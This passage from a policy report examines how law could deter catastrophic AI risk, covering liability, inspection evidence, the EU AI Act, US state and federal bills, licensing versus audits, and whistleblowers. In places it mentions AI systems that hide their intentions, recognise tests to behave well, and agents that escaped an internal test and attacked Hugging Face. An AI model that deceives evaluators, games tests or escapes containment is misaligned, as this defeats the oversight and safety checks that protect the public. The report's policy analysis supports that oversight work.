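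Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it as in committee in July. It will lapse unless legislators pass it before their session ends in January 2027.

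Illinois passed SB 315 instead, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the House approved it 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report dangerous incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $3m per violation. It gives victims no new right to sue, but the published frameworks and reports could help them prove what a developer knew.

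### Bankruptcy and rare warnings

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that limited liability, which protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, is justified only if someone can pay for the harm a company does. The article concludes that only regulation in advance will work against existential risks.

Weil's alternative of collecting the money after smaller accidents works only if there are enough of them. The invented example has 10,000 accidents for every catastrophe, so $1bn per accident is enough. With only ten, the amount would rise to $1 trillion per accident, far more than any insurer would cover. Weil accepts that his proposal would then fail to deter the most extreme risks. Nobody knows the true ratio, and a system clever enough to hide its intentions until it could do great damage might cause no smaller accidents first.

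Strict liability still requires victims to prove that a particular system caused their injury. Joint liability helps when several companies worked on the same model, but not when victims cannot tell which model an attacker used. Requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do would make an attack easier to trace.

Some contributions to a disaster are too indirect for any court to hold the contributor liable. Weil thinks that if one company published its methods and a rival rushed out an unsafe model to keep up, victims could sue the rival but not the first company.

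### Hidden near misses

Like severe criminal penalties, awards of $1bn would tempt companies to conceal accidents. A company could also pay the victims to settle quietly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and other developers and their insurers would learn very little from a confidential settlement.

On the other hand, the prospect of $20m each would give injured people and their lawyers a powerful reason to investigate. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. That would avoid giving a few victims enormous windfalls but weaken their motive to investigate. Laws that require developers to report incidents, like the one in Illinois, would help if the penalty for hiding an accident were larger than the damages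 for admitting it, but a $3m penalty is much too small for that.

Private lawsuits also depend on a victim who wants to sue. Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known near miss of 2026, formed a partnership with OpenAI instead of suing. Under Weil's proposal, OpenAI would therefore have paid no punitive damages for that intrusion, however close it had come to causing greater harm. A legislature could let the attorney general sue over the risk of such harm when the victim does not.

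### Damages for harm that has not happened

American courts would be reluctant to adopt the proposal on their own. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) concedes that they could not easily drop this requirement for AI alone. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The multiple is 50 for the $1bn award in the invented example and 200 for the awards in Weil's drug trial.

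Weil slightly overstates the case in saying that no precedent supports basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages for a company that had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost it far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill.

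A legislature could avoid some of these limits by making developers pay the state a civil penalty for the risk. It could also announce the rules before the first accident, which courts cannot do. This matters because a lawsuit can take years to produce a judgment.

Even a well-drafted law would have little influence on governments, which can often claim immunity from lawsuits, or on foreign developers with few assets in the country where they cause harm. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. If near misses prove rare, he would consider requiring developers to get government approval before releasing their most powerful models, as drug companies must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration for new medicines.

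## Inspection, audit and the power to stop a model

Government approval before release, which Weil would accept as a fallback, works only if somebody can spot a dangerous model before it causes harm. No study has measured how well inspectors can do this for AI. But inspectors have visited factories and mines for decades, and economists have measured what happened afterwards.

### Random safety inspections

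Inspectors usually visit the most dangerous workplaces first, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful. California's safety agency avoided this problem by picking some firms in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones between 1996 and 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The study found no effect on sales, jobs or credit ratings.

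Injury costs fell by more than the number of injuries, which implies that the average remaining injury cost about 18% less. Inspections may therefore have prevented serious injuries in particular, although a few very expensive claims can distort this figure.

The comparison was less random than the title suggests. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the evidence as "moderate" because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but were not selected, so they had to choose similar firms for comparison themselves. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

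The same three researchers later studied inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, OSHA used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 hazardous workplaces to inspect. The chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries causing missed work over the year of the lottery and the next three years. Inspectors visited only about 80% of them, so the effect of an actual inspection was closer to 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

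This study deserves more weight than the Californian one because it was much larger and used a real lottery. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but by much less than 9.5%. They may still be good value, since OSHA spent about $3,400 per inspection, or roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

### Publicity and disclosure

OSHA also sends a press release to local news outlets when a workplace's penalties exceed a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off have probably behaved similarly, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could attribute later differences in other workplaces' behaviour to the publicity. Nearby workplaces of the same kind had 73% fewer violations after a press release, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections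 for the same improvement.

This is unusually good evidence of general deterrence, since the workplaces that improved were not the ones OSHA had punished. But they improved only where unions were strong, probably because employers feared how their workers would react. Few AI researchers belong to unions. They have some power because they can leave for a rival, but many own shares that could lose value if their employer delayed a release.

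Investors may respond to safety information too. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) studied this rule in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* because the records were already public elsewhere, so any effect came from putting them in front of investors. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports that the study covered 151 owners. Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to mines the rule did not cover. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the owners actually changed how they worked.

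But Congress passed the rule three months after the Upper Big Branch explosion. Listed companies may have felt more pressure after that disaster than private ones, so some of the improvement might have happened without the rule.

These studies broadly agree with Schell-Busey and colleagues' finding that regulation reduces corporate offending. But factory inspectors have two advantages that AI inspectors don't have yet. They know what a missing machine guard looks like, and injuries are common enough to show whether inspections work.

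### The rules for AI developers

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to show how they manage catastrophic risks.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must show | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally those trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Tests, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
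| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500m | A safety framework, a report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days | State officials, with no compulsory audit | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Similar documents, and incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1m, then $3m for later violations | January 2027 |
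| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework and incident reports | An independent auditor, every year | $3m per violation | Probably January 2027, the state's default date |

Only the EU has a clear power to take a model off the market. Its AI Office can demand documents, have experts test a model, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The EU's fines are also much larger than California's. A company with $40bn in annual revenue could owe $1.2bn in the EU, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1m.

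None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model or using it internally. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market and exempt earlier research and development, although a developer must notify the AI Office once it knows that a model will pass the computing threshold. California comes closer to regulating internal use by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models, but no official has to approve that use. The lack of required approval for internal use is a serious gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

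*How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes an analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress, who complained while California was debating SB 53 that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Punishing missing paperwork is partly an advantage, because the state can act before anybody is hurt. But the paperwork has to reflect what the company does. Illinois's annual audit is therefore a sensible addition, though an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan will not object to a weak plan.

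### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would go further than the state laws. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. A developer with revenue over $50m and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

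A developer with revenue over $5bn and at least $10bn in AI spending over the same period would also need an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the framework was good enough, examine internal use as well as release, and report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. This goes beyond the chemical industry's certification, which checked management systems. But the assessor would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either.

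Under the federal bill, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including any loss of control of a frontier model. California's law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face breach would therefore have been reportable under the federal bill, but probably not under California's law.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last 45 days. The company could demand a hearing within the department, but courts could not lift the order at this stage unless the company challenged the law as unconstitutional.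 The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it.

Anyone who violated an order would owe up to $10m a day. A company with $40bn in annual revenue takes in about $110m a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop, as Massey Energy did with its mine safety fines. The bill therefore also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations. This threat is more credible than the Sanders–Casar bill's threat of long sentences, because prosecutors would only have to show that somebody knew about a specific order and disobeyed it.

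The bill is weaker before a danger becomes imminent. The assessor can recommend corrections, but the bill itself does not penalise a company that refuses to make them. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that championed licensed assessors, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses earlier.

### Anthropic's draft bill

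In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing legislators its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

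Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but lists fewer causes. The House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, so a model that helped terrorists make nerve gas could fall outside Anthropic's draft. Neither bill would let the government stop a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model, because no federal agency could suspend it on its own.

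Anthropic's spokesperson called these "sensible policies" and said the government would gain the power to "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had offered, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

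Anthropic also has a direct interest in who can stop a model. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force it to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

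Requiring a judge's approval helps prevent a president from using the power to punish a company he dislikes. It need not cause much delay, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Evidence is the harder problem, because the department might have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent with only a few disputed tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the decision later, which suits a danger that could spread in a day.

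### Overriding state laws

Both proposals would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its draft fits that statement only if the federal law it proposes is strong enough to replace the state rules.

Industry groups want a single standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, warned in December that conflicting state rules were costly, especially for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker when applied to frontier rules than to most technology laws, because frontier rules mostly apply to very large companies.

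Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build better AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. Keeping the state laws would offer some protection if a commerce secretary did not want to act, but a state that can only impose fines is a poor substitute for an official who can stop a model.

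### One model under two systems

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. The model can break into the software that runs power stations, but nobody knows this yet. The developer wants its staff to use the model immediately and plans to release it on 1 June.

Under a licensing system, the developer would need permission before each of these steps, much as a drug company needs approval to test a medicine on people and again to sell it. On 1 March the developer might have permission only to test the model in a sealed environment. If the tests revealed the dangerous ability, the regulator could refuse to allow wider use until the developer had added safeguards.

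Under an audit-and-report system like the FRONTIER Act, staff could start using the model on 1 March. If the assessor last reported in January, its next regular report might not arrive until July, a month after release. Suppose the developer's own tests reveal the ability on 15 March. The discovery alone is not a reportable incident, but the developer must send the government a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months. An assessor monitoring the company closely might see the results sooner. If it found its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the department, or 72 hours if the danger was imminent. The secretary could then stop the model the same day.

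| Stage | Licensing | Audit and report |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The regulator can refuse permission | The developer decides, unless the secretary finds an imminent risk |
| Before internal use | The regulator can refuse after seeing the tests | The developer decides, with the same exception |
| During internal use | The regulator can suspend the licence | The assessor can raise the alarm and the secretary can order a stop |
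| Before release | The regulator can refuse a second licence | The developer publishes a report and can release the model that day |
| After release | The regulator can withdraw the licence | The secretary can order a stop |

Licensing differs from auditing mainly in that it holds a model back when nobody is sure the model is safe. The developer loses time as a result, whereas an audit system lets the developer continue and leaves the public with the risk. Licensing is therefore better for models whose first mistake could be catastrophic, while audits are enough for models whose mistakes people can notice and repair.

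Neither system helps if the model escapes during testing. The regulator would also have to set containment rules before testing began and check that the test environment was sealed.

### Who pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would bar compliance auditors from having a financial stake in the developer or accepting payment that depends on their findings, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on payment. But under both proposals developers could apparently choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wrote a harsh report might lose the contract.

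An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to industrial plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The Commerce Department could assign AI assessors in the same way and pay them from a fee charged to developers.

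The FRONTIER Act relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it would mean that a careless assessor risked only its business.

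Officials would still have to judge the assessors' work, and developers can pay experts far more than governments do. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit people able to test unreleased models. But a regulator that relies heavily on a company's own experts can lose its independence. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of its certification work on the 737 MAX.

A government can also have the expertise and choose not to use it. The FRONTIER Act would allow but not require the secretary to stop a dangerous model, and President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. If the secretary had to publish a reason each time they declined an assessor's request for an order, inaction would be harder to hide.

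### Imperfect tests and delay

Both systems depend on tests that can miss dangers. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, or gain a dangerous ability only when users connect it to new tools.

Harmless models can also fail a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, it would flag four dangerous ones and nine or ten harmless ones, and would miss one dangerous model. A regulator that banned every flagged model would block more than twice as many harmless models as dangerous ones. It would do better to test the flagged models more thoroughly and keep watching the ones that passed.

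Those further tests take time. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review most new medicines in about ten months, and an AI model may be out of date by then. Legislators could give the regulator a deadline, but they would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would reward companies that flooded officials with documents, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed agency halt the industry. A reasonable compromise would be a short deadline that officials could extend only by giving written reasons.

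### Whistleblowers and lies

Inspectors mostly see what a company shows them. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector. Similarly, an AI company's employees may be the only people who know about a dangerous test result, and they are also the people the company can most easily punish for revealing it.

California protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report those risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft would also require whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no whistleblower section, although it would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. A Utah bill would have let whistleblowers sue, but it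 failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Protection from dismissal may not be enough for a whistleblower who would lose valuable shares or future jobs in a small industry. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, the reward from a $1m penalty would be at most $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year, so rewards would need larger penalties or separate funding.

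Employees are more likely to refuse to hide a test result if hiding it could send them to prison. Lying is much easier to prosecute than causing a disaster, because prosecutors can compare what a manager told the inspector with what the manager knew. They charged Boeing with this kind of deception only after two crashes. With regular inspections and protected whistleblowers, they might discover a lie about an AI model in time to stop the model.

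The FRONTIER Act provides only civil penalties for false statements. Under a separate federal law, knowingly lying to the government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but it is less clear whether that law covers lies to a private assessor. Defying an emergency order could bring ten years. A manager could therefore face a lighter sentence for hiding evidence that would have led to an order than for disobeying one. Congress could fix this by making it a serious crime to deceive a licensed assessor. Such a law would not punish an engineer for an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong, so it would not discourage honest reporting the way punishing people for an accident can.
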